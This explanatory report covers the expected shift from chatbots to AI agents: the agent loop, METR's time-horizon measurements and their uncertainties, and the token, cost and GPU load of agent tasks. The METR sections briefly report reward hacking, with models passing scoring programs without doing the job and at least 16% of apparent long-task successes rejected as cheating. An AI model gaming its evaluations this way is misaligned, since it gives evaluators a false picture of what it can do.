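# Why the AI industry expects a shift from chatbots to agents that carry out multi-step tasks

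## What changes when a chatbot becomes an agent

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues, and it produces new text one small piece at a time. Most people first used one as a chatbot. They typed a question, the model wrote an answer, and nothing more happened until they typed again. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, made chatbots familiar. The companies that build models, and the companies that supply them with chips and computing time, expect agents to overtake chatbots. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can open files, run commands or search the web, take in the result, and carry on until a task is finished.

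A programmer is working on the software for an online shop. One of its tests, short programs that check whether other code gives the right result, orders $100 of goods with a 10% discount code, and the total comes out at $100 instead of $90. Why does the test fail?

A programmer who asks a chatbot about a failing test pastes in the test, the pricing code and the error message. The chatbot replies that the code treats capital and lower-case letters as different, so the discount didn't apply when the customer typed "Spring10" and the shop's list had "spring10". It suggests converting what the customer types to lower case. That may well be right, but the programmer still has to make the change, run the test and deal with whatever else breaks.

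An agent with permission to fix the fault works on the project itself:

1. The model requests a run of the failing test. The error message comes back: expected 90, got 100.
2. It requests a search for the discount code, which turns up two files.
3. It requests the first file, which contains the letter-by-letter comparison.
4. It requests an edit that converts the customer's code to lower case.
5. It requests the test again, and the test passes.
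6. It requests all the project's tests. One that used to pass now fails.
7. It requests the second file, where a few old discount codes are in capitals.
8. It requests an edit that converts those to lower case too.
9. It requests all the tests again, and they pass.
10. The model writes a short account of the two changes and requests nothing more, so the loop ends.

A tool call is a request to run something outside the model, and a step is one call to the model plus the tool action that follows it. A turn is the whole run, from the programmer's instruction to the stop. If the programmer then asks for an extra test, that second turn belongs to the same session because it shares the files and the history. The model only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to act on it. The harness builds the model's input, runs the tool calls, returns the results and enforces permissions,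 for instance by checking with the programmer before it deletes a file. The commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a mistake can do little damage.

Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and the agent needed ten rounds of it where the chatbot needed one. A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole input and computes intermediate results for every token. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time. The text the model receives at each step is its context. The model stores nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the record each time. By step 9, the context holds the programmer's question, the tool descriptions, both files and the output of every command so far.

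Servers avoid much of the repeated work through prefix caching, which stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. When a new input begins with exactly the same text, the server runs prefill only on the rest. The input still grows at every step, so a long task uses far more tokens than appear in the agent's visible output.

In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ten agent applications under controlled conditions. The applications made 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls to handle 4,641 requests, or about 14 model calls and 25 tool calls per request. (One model output can contain several tool calls.) The number of calls varies widely between applications, because the ten include a simple pipeline that looks up documents and answers from them, as well as coding and research agents that run much longer. Including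 the pipeline also shows that the boundary between chatbots and agents is not sharp. A chatbot that runs one web search before it answers has made a tool call, and whether to count it as an agent is a matter of choice.

### Where the expectation came from

The loop took its usual form in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022), which prompted PaLM, a Google language model, to alternate between a written thought, an action, and the resulting observation. The model produces each action from the context, which contains all observations and actions so far. A thought counts as an action, but it changes only the context. With one or two worked examples, the method beat systems trained on thousands of cases by 34 percentage points on a text game of household chores and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. On question answering, a frequent failure was that the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts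 and actions.

In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop of this kind to work on any goal a user typed in. It was hugely popular but mostly did not work. In April a reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried it and a rival, BabyAGI, and found no practical use that either handled well. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between people and AI with 466 questions that people find easy but that usually take several steps with web pages or files. People got 92% right, while GPT-4 got 15% using plugins (add-on tools) that the researchers chose by hand. AutoGPT, which chose its own tools, averaged 5% in the results table of *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), compared with 4% for GPT-4 without tools.

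The AI industry expects a shift to agents partly because fairly modest gains in the underlying model can make an impractical agent useful. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the agent never repairs an error, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. An agent that reruns a test and corrects its own errors succeeds more often than this.

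Those gains came over the next two years. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) recounts that commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 and Cohere's Command R became better at tool calling. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024 and released the full version that December. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate tokens before answering. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best agents, using models from 2025, scored about 65% on GAIA. That score is only roughly comparable with AutoGPT's 5%, because it was on GAIA's public validation questions and AutoGPT's was on the private test set. At the start of 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research and Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code followed.

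In *Reflections*, a post of January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'". That March, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told the company's annual conference that inference would be "one of the most important workloads in the next decade" because of reasoning models and agents (NVIDIA, *GTC 2025*, 2025). In his next keynote, a year later, he spoke of the shift to agents as something that had already happened. With Claude Code, he said, "you don't ask the AI what, where, when, how"; you tell it to create, do and build (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026).

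### Four claims in one

The industry's expectation combines four claims: that models can now finish long tasks, that people will delegate such tasks to them, that each delegated task needs far more computing than answering a question, and that customers will pay more for finished work than for answers. Any one of these could be true without the others.

The easiest question to test is whether models can finish long tasks. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the hours a skilled person would need. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), traces a move from scoring a chatbot's final answer to scoring an agent's "task closure", meaning whether the files and anything else it worked on end up in the intended state. The chatbot's diagnosis of the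 discount bug would have passed a test of the final answer, but its proposed fix, applied as written, would have failed a test of task closure because it broke the old codes.

Whether people delegate tasks to an agent depends on habit and trust as well as on the agent's ability. The user has to describe the task, give the agent access to files or accounts, and check the result, which for a small job can take longer than doing it. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went on to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport quotes him a year later in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, which, as its title indicates, concludes that this did not happen. Palazzolo and Muppidi, in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?*, also called Altman's forecast overly optimistic. Both pieces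 look back on a single year, so they don't refute the claim in general, but they are a reason not to assume that people will use agents just because the agents are capable.

An agent needs more computing than a chatbot because its loop makes more model calls, each with a longer context. In March 2025, Huang said the industry needed "easily 100 times more" computing than it had thought it needed a year before (BizTech, 2025). That figure covers both agents and reasoning models, and it compares a need with an earlier forecast, so it does not give the ratio between the computing used for an agent's task and for a chatbot's answer. Cost also depends heavily on the choice of model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, one run through GAIA's 165 public questions cost $666 with Claude Opus 4 and $122 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about $4.04 and $0.74 a question, and the two scores were within a point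 of each other.

On price, Huang argues that "AI is not a tool. AI is work", a line from a speech that *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025) summarises. He seems to mean that a company pays for tools out of its software budget and for work out of its wage bill, which is much larger. But if several sellers offer agents that finish the same task, competition should push the price down towards the cost of the computing, whatever the work is worth to the buyer. Tasks that need more computing also mean more sales for a chip maker, but they raise costs for a company that sells access to a model and leave it worse off unless customers pay more.

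The people who make these claims often sell the models or the chips. Altman runs OpenAI, and Nvidia's financial interest is clear from the title of Seipel (2025), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI agents are ‘a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity’*. Some of the researchers have commercial ties too. Aubakirova and colleagues work at OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, and at the venture capital firm a16z, and several of Zhang's co-authors work at Tencent, which builds its own models. These interests affect which figures the companies publish, but they don't make the claims false, and the companies hold usage records that outsiders cannot collect.

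### Three senses of "shift"

"Usage is shifting to agents" can refer to agents' share of tokens and computing, their share of requests, the share of people who use them, or the share of work they do. These shares can differ widely. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a thousand people each ask a chatbot ten questions a day, at 2,000 tokens a question. Ten of them also give an agent two tasks a day, and each task takes 50 model calls and a million tokens. The questions and the tasks each use 20 million tokens a day, so agents account for half of all tokens even though only 1% of the people use them.

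Agents' share of requests depends on what counts as a request. They receive 20 of the 10,020 human instructions, or 0.2%, but they make 1,000 of the 11,000 model calls, or 9%. Companies that serve models log each call as a request. Agents use half of the tokens but probably less than half of the computing, because they resend a lot of old text, and a token that the server reads from its prefix cache takes much less processing than a new one.

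Work is the hardest to count. The ten people may have handed over most of their jobs or one dull chore each, and the token total doesn't show which. For Nvidia's forecast to come true, only the share of computing has to rise, and a small number of heavy users could bring that about. Altman went further in the same sentence, writing that agents might "materially change the output of companies". That is a claim about work, and agents using half of the world's tokens would not be enough to establish it.

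## METR's measurements of how long a task models can finish

People can only hand over work that agents can finish, and the best-known evidence on that is the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes both figures from The Information's coverage of a METR report of 20 November 2026.

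METR's earlier tasks were becoming too easy for the models, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones whose answers a program can't simply check. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

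### How METR arrives at a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (the original title lacked the word "Software"). They timed people on a set of tasks and then ran models on the same tasks, starting with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. METR has since enlarged the set and corrected parts of the analysis, but the procedure is much the same.

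The set METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Most come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each task has to be self-contained and form a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

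METR then pays skilled contractors to do the tasks as fast as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the models get. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In the original study, they earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no usable time from a contractor, it uses an estimate.

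Next, METR puts a model in a harness, adjusts the harness on a small practice set, and runs the agent about six times on every task. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a pass from the scoring program without doing the job. Each run then counts as a pass or a fail, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR estimates h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p is 0.5 for any β, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

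Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model then has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance on a 12-hour task and a 33% chance on a 40-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, so a headline could accurately give its horizon as either 12 hours or 70 minutes, depending on the success rate used.

GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in February 2025, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes that April. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes in August, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, reached four hours and 50 minutes. METR's David Rein discusses the last figure in an interview for AXRP's episode *47* (2026). Kwa and colleagues had put the horizon's doubling time since 2019 at about seven months and thought that it might have shortened since 2024. METR's fit to models released after 2023 gives a shorter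 doubling time of 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 3.6 months (about 110 days) reported in November falls inside that interval.

The growth surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40 hours, a working week. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Kwa and colleagues had projected that agents would manage many month-long software tasks by 2030. A working month is about two doublings beyond a working week, so at the recent pace the horizon would reach a month around the middle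 of 2027.

### Errors and repairs

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes only 36% of 20-step tasks. If a check, such as running the tests after each edit, lets it catch and repair nine errors in ten, unrepaired errors fall from 5% of steps to 0.5%. Its chance of finishing then rises to about 90%, even though the model makes as many mistakes as before.

The same arithmetic shows how a horizon can grow so fast. If an agent makes an unrepaired error on 5% of its steps, it has an even chance of lasting about 14 steps. At 0.5%, it has an even chance of lasting about 138. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can finish, so a horizon that doubles every four months needs an unrepaired error rate that halves every four months.

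*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this idea to METR's early data. If an agent has the same small chance of failing for every minute that the task would take a person, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, and its 80% horizon is always about a third of its 50% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes, which is close to that ratio.

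GPT-5's results fit the idea less well. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random slips, most of those tasks would show mixed results. Some failures must come from things the model can't do at all, and catching slips doesn't fix those.

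Asking a model to reconsider its answer also sometimes spoils a correct one, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out. If the check in the example above also ruined 1% of the correct steps, the chance of getting through 20 steps would drop from 90% to about 75%. The same paper describes experiments in which models made more errors per step after earlier errors when they answered without reasoning first. With its reasoning switched on, Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was still fairly accurate at step 100.

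A coding agent has an advantage here, because a failing test gives it information it didn't generate itself. In the discount-code example, the agent discovered it had broken the old codes only because it ran all the tests. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the growth in horizons to greater reliability, the ability to adapt to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. They don't list fluent writing. GPT-4 already wrote fluently in 2023, when AutoGPT used it to work on its own and mostly failed.

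### Games without instructions

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, but ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives none. The player has to work out the rules and goals of small abstract games by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a low score can mean an inefficient solution as well as a failure. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%.

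In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result ARC Prize verified, on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, so the adapted setup added about 30 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The standard-setup scores are safer to compare with March's, and they still rose from almost nothing to more than 70% in eight months.

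This evidence complements METR's because the games reward exploring and changing course and require no knowledge of software. But they are small and self-contained and have a definite solution, so a model that learns an unfamiliar game quickly may still lose track of what it is doing in a week-long project.

### How firm the numbers are

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could finish tasks of about 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it found a mistake in its analysis, a penalty term that had flattened every model's curve, and correcting it lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

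The interval is so wide mainly because there are few long tasks. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). None takes more than 30 hours. People's times on the longest tasks are also more often estimated than measured. In May METR added a notice to its chart that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured with the January set. The horizon of a working week reported in November comes from the set with longer tasks, so the notice doesn't apply to it directly, but longer tasks are also harder to time.

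METR (2026), a March post on its modelling assumptions, describes other sources of error. The curve assumes that a model almost never fails a very short task, but models sometimes do. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The same change nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours.

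The choice of tasks matters even more. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to seven hours and 11 minutes. The author suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at the handful of optimisation problems among the public tasks. Leaked answers could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. Cheating inflates the figures as well. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

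The human times are also uncertain. The March post estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which raises the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though the author can't rule out anything between zero and 60%.

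Another correction would raise the horizons. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that half the people fail looks shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failed attempts too raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate doesn't change. The growth rate could be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

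Doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Some of the growth before 2025, when the best models passed through that range, is therefore less impressive than it looked. Outside that range, the relation is close to a straight line, so the result gives no reason to discount the growth since then.

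METR's estimate of how fast horizons are growing is thus much more reliable than its estimate for any one model. Most of these objections don't undermine the claim that horizons have been doubling about every four months, but a horizon estimated at 12 hours could easily be 7 or 20.

### From the tests to real work

People often use METR's chart to argue for more than it measures. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who post the chart usually imply that models may soon replace a large share of office workers.

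METR rejects several of these readings. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of anyone's job. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who does know it would often finish sooner. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

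The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that success drops substantially when people, instead of an automatic test, judge the whole result, since a colleague might reject an edit that passes its tests.

Training widens the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a program can score each attempt, as in coding, mathematics and all of METR's original tasks. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show and people may disagree about it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models did worse on them.

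METR kept to the distinction when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, calling the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks" (METR, 2026). It based that judgment mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents the sharpest challenge to METR's trend, comparing it with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' use of AI. Extending the trend to the best models of September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he compares the same models on both sides.

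The 26.7 hours isn't a METR measurement. Naam derives it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete, which would lower any success rate, and an addendum to his essay discusses that objection. Even if such problems explained half the gap, the rest would be very large, and it would be in the direction that METR's own results on messy tasks suggest. Naam's figures are a strong reason not to read a horizon in hours as the length of an assignment that an employee can safely hand over, though they don't show that models are failing to improve at real work.

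Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, got a similar result on a smaller scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index.

An agent with a 50% success rate can still be useful if its work is quick to check. Suppose a job takes ten hours by hand. If the user spends one hour checking the agent's result and redoes the job when the agent fails, the job takes six hours on average, a saving of four. If checking takes five hours, the agent saves nothing. Leaving aside the time spent writing instructions, an agent saves time only when its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the job takes by hand. Tests can check a code change in minutes, but checking a market report or a research plan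 may mean going through most of the sources again, and an agent would then have to succeed far more than half the time to be worth using.

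## Why one coding task takes so many tokens

Somebody has to pay for the computing an agent uses, whether or not the result is good. Most of that computing goes into reading, because the harness resends the whole record of the task to the model at every step.

### How the reading adds up

Suppose the first input is S tokens long and each step adds a tokens to the record, counting both what the model writes and what the tool returns. The first step reads S tokens, the second reads S + a, the third S + 2a, and step n reads S + (n − 1)a. Over n steps the model reads

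nS + a·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in all. The first term is the opening text, which the model reads n times. The second is the growing record, and it rises roughly with the square of the number of steps.

A coding task might start with 10,000 tokens of text and run for 50 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens, 200 of them written by the model. Reading the opening text at every step would take 500,000 tokens, and reading the text added by earlier steps would take another 1,225,000. The model would read 1,725,000 tokens in total to write 10,000. *AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 187 tokens for a chat question and 299 for an answer. The coding task would use about 3,600 times as many tokens as a question and answer of those lengths.

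The assumptions are round numbers, but they are not excessive. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, declaring the company's standard browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request, and an average web page is about 2,500 tokens.

Long tasks use disproportionately many tokens because part of the total grows with the square of the number of steps. Under the same assumptions, an agent reads 5.95 million tokens over a 100-step task, 3.4 times as many as over the 50-step task. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every four months. If a task that takes a person twice as long also takes an agent twice as many steps (a rough assumption), the tokens per task grow much faster than the length of the tasks.

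A large item also adds more tokens the earlier it enters the record. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens. If the agent opens one at step 10, the paper stays in the input for the remaining 40 steps and adds about five million tokens, nearly three times as many as the rest of the task.

### What prefix caching saves

The server has already processed nearly all of this text. Of the 1,725,000 tokens, only 59,000 are new: the opening 10,000, and 1,000 more at each of the 49 later steps. Prefix caching lets the server skip most of the work on the rest. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) says that the data Codex sends over a session grows quadratically, but the model's work grows only linearly as long as it can reuse the cached work.

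Providers pass on part of the saving to customers. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens of ordinary input, $0.50 for input read from the cache, $6.25 for new input that the server also stores in the cache, and $25 for output. Without caching, the 50-step task would cost $8.88: $8.63 for input and $0.25 for output. With caching, it costs $1.45: $0.83 for cached input, $0.37 for new input and $0.25 for output. The chat exchange costs about $0.008, nearly all of it for the answer. So the task uses about 3,600 times as many tokens as the chat exchange but costs about 170 times as much.

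Two sources support those Opus 4.6 prices. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* says the Opus rate did not change between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, and a rate card from Anthropic lists the same figures for Opus 4.8. Newer models have different rates. The table prices the same task and chat exchange on five models, with all prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Cached read | Cache write | Output | Task, no caching | Task, with caching | Task ÷ chat exchange |
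|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 25 | $8.88 | $1.45 | 173 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 5 | $1.78 | $0.29 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 5 | 20 | $7.10 | $0.83 | 123 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 0.20 | 10 | 40 | $14.20 | $1.32 | 98 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 0.40 | 10 | 40 | $14.20 | $1.66 | 123 |

The Fable rates come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, except the cache write rate, which is assumed to be Anthropic's usual 1.25 times the input price. The OpenAI rates come from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

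Cached reads have fallen furthest in price, from a tenth of the ordinary input price on Opus 4.6 to a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. As a result, they made up 57% of the bill for the task on Opus 4.6 but only 25% on Fable 5.2, where new input is the largest item.

The old and new Claude prices are not quite comparable. eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* notes that Anthropic changed how its models divide text into tokens with Opus 4.7, so the same text now makes roughly 30% more tokens. If that applies to Opus 5.5 too, the task costs about $1.08 on that model, which is a quarter less than on Opus 4.6 rather than the 43% less implied by the table. GPT-6.2 Astra also costs twice as much for input, and one and a half times as much for output, on any request above 272,000 input tokens. The example task's last input is only 59,000 tokens long, but a session that kept growing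 at the same rate would pass that threshold at step 264.

All of this depends on the cache, which works only if the start of the input matches exactly. Codex therefore adds to the end of the record and avoids changing anything earlier. Bolin's list of things that break the match includes changing the model, the available tools or the sandbox settings partway through. An early version of Codex caused cache misses by listing some outside tools in an inconsistent order. One miss at step 40 of the example task, on Opus 4.6, adds about 28 cents, or a fifth of the whole bill. Caches also expire, after five minutes on Anthropic's cheapest setting, so a slow test suite can also cause a miss.

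### What AgentPerfBench measured

The price customers pay may differ from what the work costs to run. AgentPerfBench, published in September 2026 by researchers at Imperial College London, Cambridge and Oxford, measures the load on the hardware. Its premise is that the usual speed tests for AI servers imitate a chatbot answering one short question at a time, while a growing share of real traffic comes from agents.

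Lau and colleagues replayed publicly available recorded sessions on servers they controlled. The sessions were chats from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and agent runs on three benchmarks: SWE-Bench (repairing software faults), TerminalBench (command-line jobs) and OSWorld (tasks in ordinary desktop programs). They also built synthetic sessions, which are cheaper to run on new hardware, by using random tokens in the same pattern of lengths. For coding, response times in the synthetic sessions at first differed from the real ones by about 22%. The error fell to about 2% once the synthetic sessions shared an identical opening of 1,024 tokens, as real ones do, so a speed test for agents is inaccurate if it ignores caching.

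The first three columns below are medians from AgentPerfBench. The last two are products of those medians, so they are only rough totals, because a product of medians is not the median of the products.

| Work | Tokens read per call | Tokens written per call | Calls | Tokens in all | Multiple of one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chat question | 187 | 299 | 1 | 486 | 1 |
| Chat session | 1,291 | 169 | 10 | 14,600 | 30 |
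| Computer-use agent | 1,399 | 85 | 8 | 11,900 | 24 |
| Terminal agent | 7,811 | 31 | 61 | 478,000 | 980 |
| Coding agent | 9,995 | 32 | 85 | 852,000 | 1,750 |

The recorded coding sessions use about half as many tokens as the example task, even though they have more steps. This is partly because the tests cut sessions off at a maximum context, which was 32,000 tokens for some models. Token use varies much more between kinds of agent. An agent that clicks through a desktop program in eight steps uses fewer tokens than a ten-message chat.

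The researchers measured a server's capacity by keeping a fixed number of requests open at once and raising that number until the server stopped completing more of them per second. Most speed tests try only one level of load. With Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B running on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU), the server completed 13.5 requests per second for chat, 6.5 for computer use, 3.0 for terminal work and 2.4 for coding. The median wait for the first token of a reply was about a third of a second for chat and nearly 12 seconds for coding.

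The change in throughput varied by model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B fell from 11.0 requests per second on chat to 3.2 on coding, but the larger Qwen3.5-27B, on two GPUs, only fell from 6.0 to 5.3. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b completed slightly more coding requests per second than chat requests, 16.5 against 15.3, although the wait for the first token was still about eight times as long for coding. Its throughput probably held up because gpt-oss uses only a small part of its network for each token, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs, and because a coding step in this test produced about 32 tokens, compared with about 250 for a chat reply.

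Each request measured here is one step of a task, so the computing for a whole task is the total across its steps. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, 50 coding steps occupy the GPU for about 21 seconds, in which time it could have answered about 280 chat messages. The same calculation gives about 170 messages for Qwen3.5-9B, 57 for Qwen3.5-27B, 46 for gpt-oss-20b and 40 for gpt-oss-120b. By these figures, a 50-step coding task takes roughly 40 to 280 times as much computing as a chat message. That range includes the price multiples of 100 to 170 and is far below the token multiples.

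### Why long inputs strain a GPU differently

A GPU's speed on a task can be limited by how fast it does arithmetic or how fast it fetches data from its memory. The H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second and fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or about 295 operations for each byte. Arithmetic speed limits work that needs more operations per byte than that, and memory speed limits work that needs fewer.

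In prefill, the GPU loads the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and applies them to thousands of input tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic per byte loaded. In decode, it loads the weights again for each new token of a reply, so it does little arithmetic per byte. Chat is mostly decode. Lau and colleagues calculate that chat on LLaMA-3.1-8B peaks at 181 operations per byte, which is below the break-even point. They calculate that coding sessions reach 2,409, about eight times that point.

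A server can also run out of memory. Caching requires storing intermediate results, which take up more space as the context grows. For this model they take 0.075 gigabytes for a context of 512 tokens and 4.43 gigabytes for one of 32,000. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, and the model itself takes 16, which leaves room for about 850 short conversations or about 14 long ones. Eighty simultaneous coding sessions would need 155 gigabytes. A server without enough memory has to handle fewer sessions at once, move the stored results elsewhere, or discard them and do the prefill again. The memory limit is probably much of the reason LLaMA-3.1-8B did so badly on coding work, though the study didn't measure how often the server discarded results.

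Extra load increased throughput for chat but reduced it for some agent set-ups. When the researchers raised the number of simultaneous requests from 200 to 320, median chat throughput rose by 11%. Of 66 comparable agent set-ups, 41 stayed within 10% of their earlier throughput and 15 lost more than 10%.

Ding, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Observation, Not Prediction*, describe the same kind of work differently. In their recorded coding sessions, the first input runs to tens of thousands of tokens, but later steps add only hundreds. Caching cut the wait for a first token on long inputs roughly a hundredfold. They conclude that a session is one prefill (processing the input) limited by arithmetic, followed by a long stretch limited by memory. Their experiments used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, so that the caches would fit.

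The two accounts are compatible if the cache determines which one applies. Lau and colleagues' prefill figures are based on the GPU processing the full length of each input, whereas in the example task 97% of the tokens come from the cache. An agent session mostly needs memory while its input stays cached, but it also needs a great deal of computation if the cache is lost.

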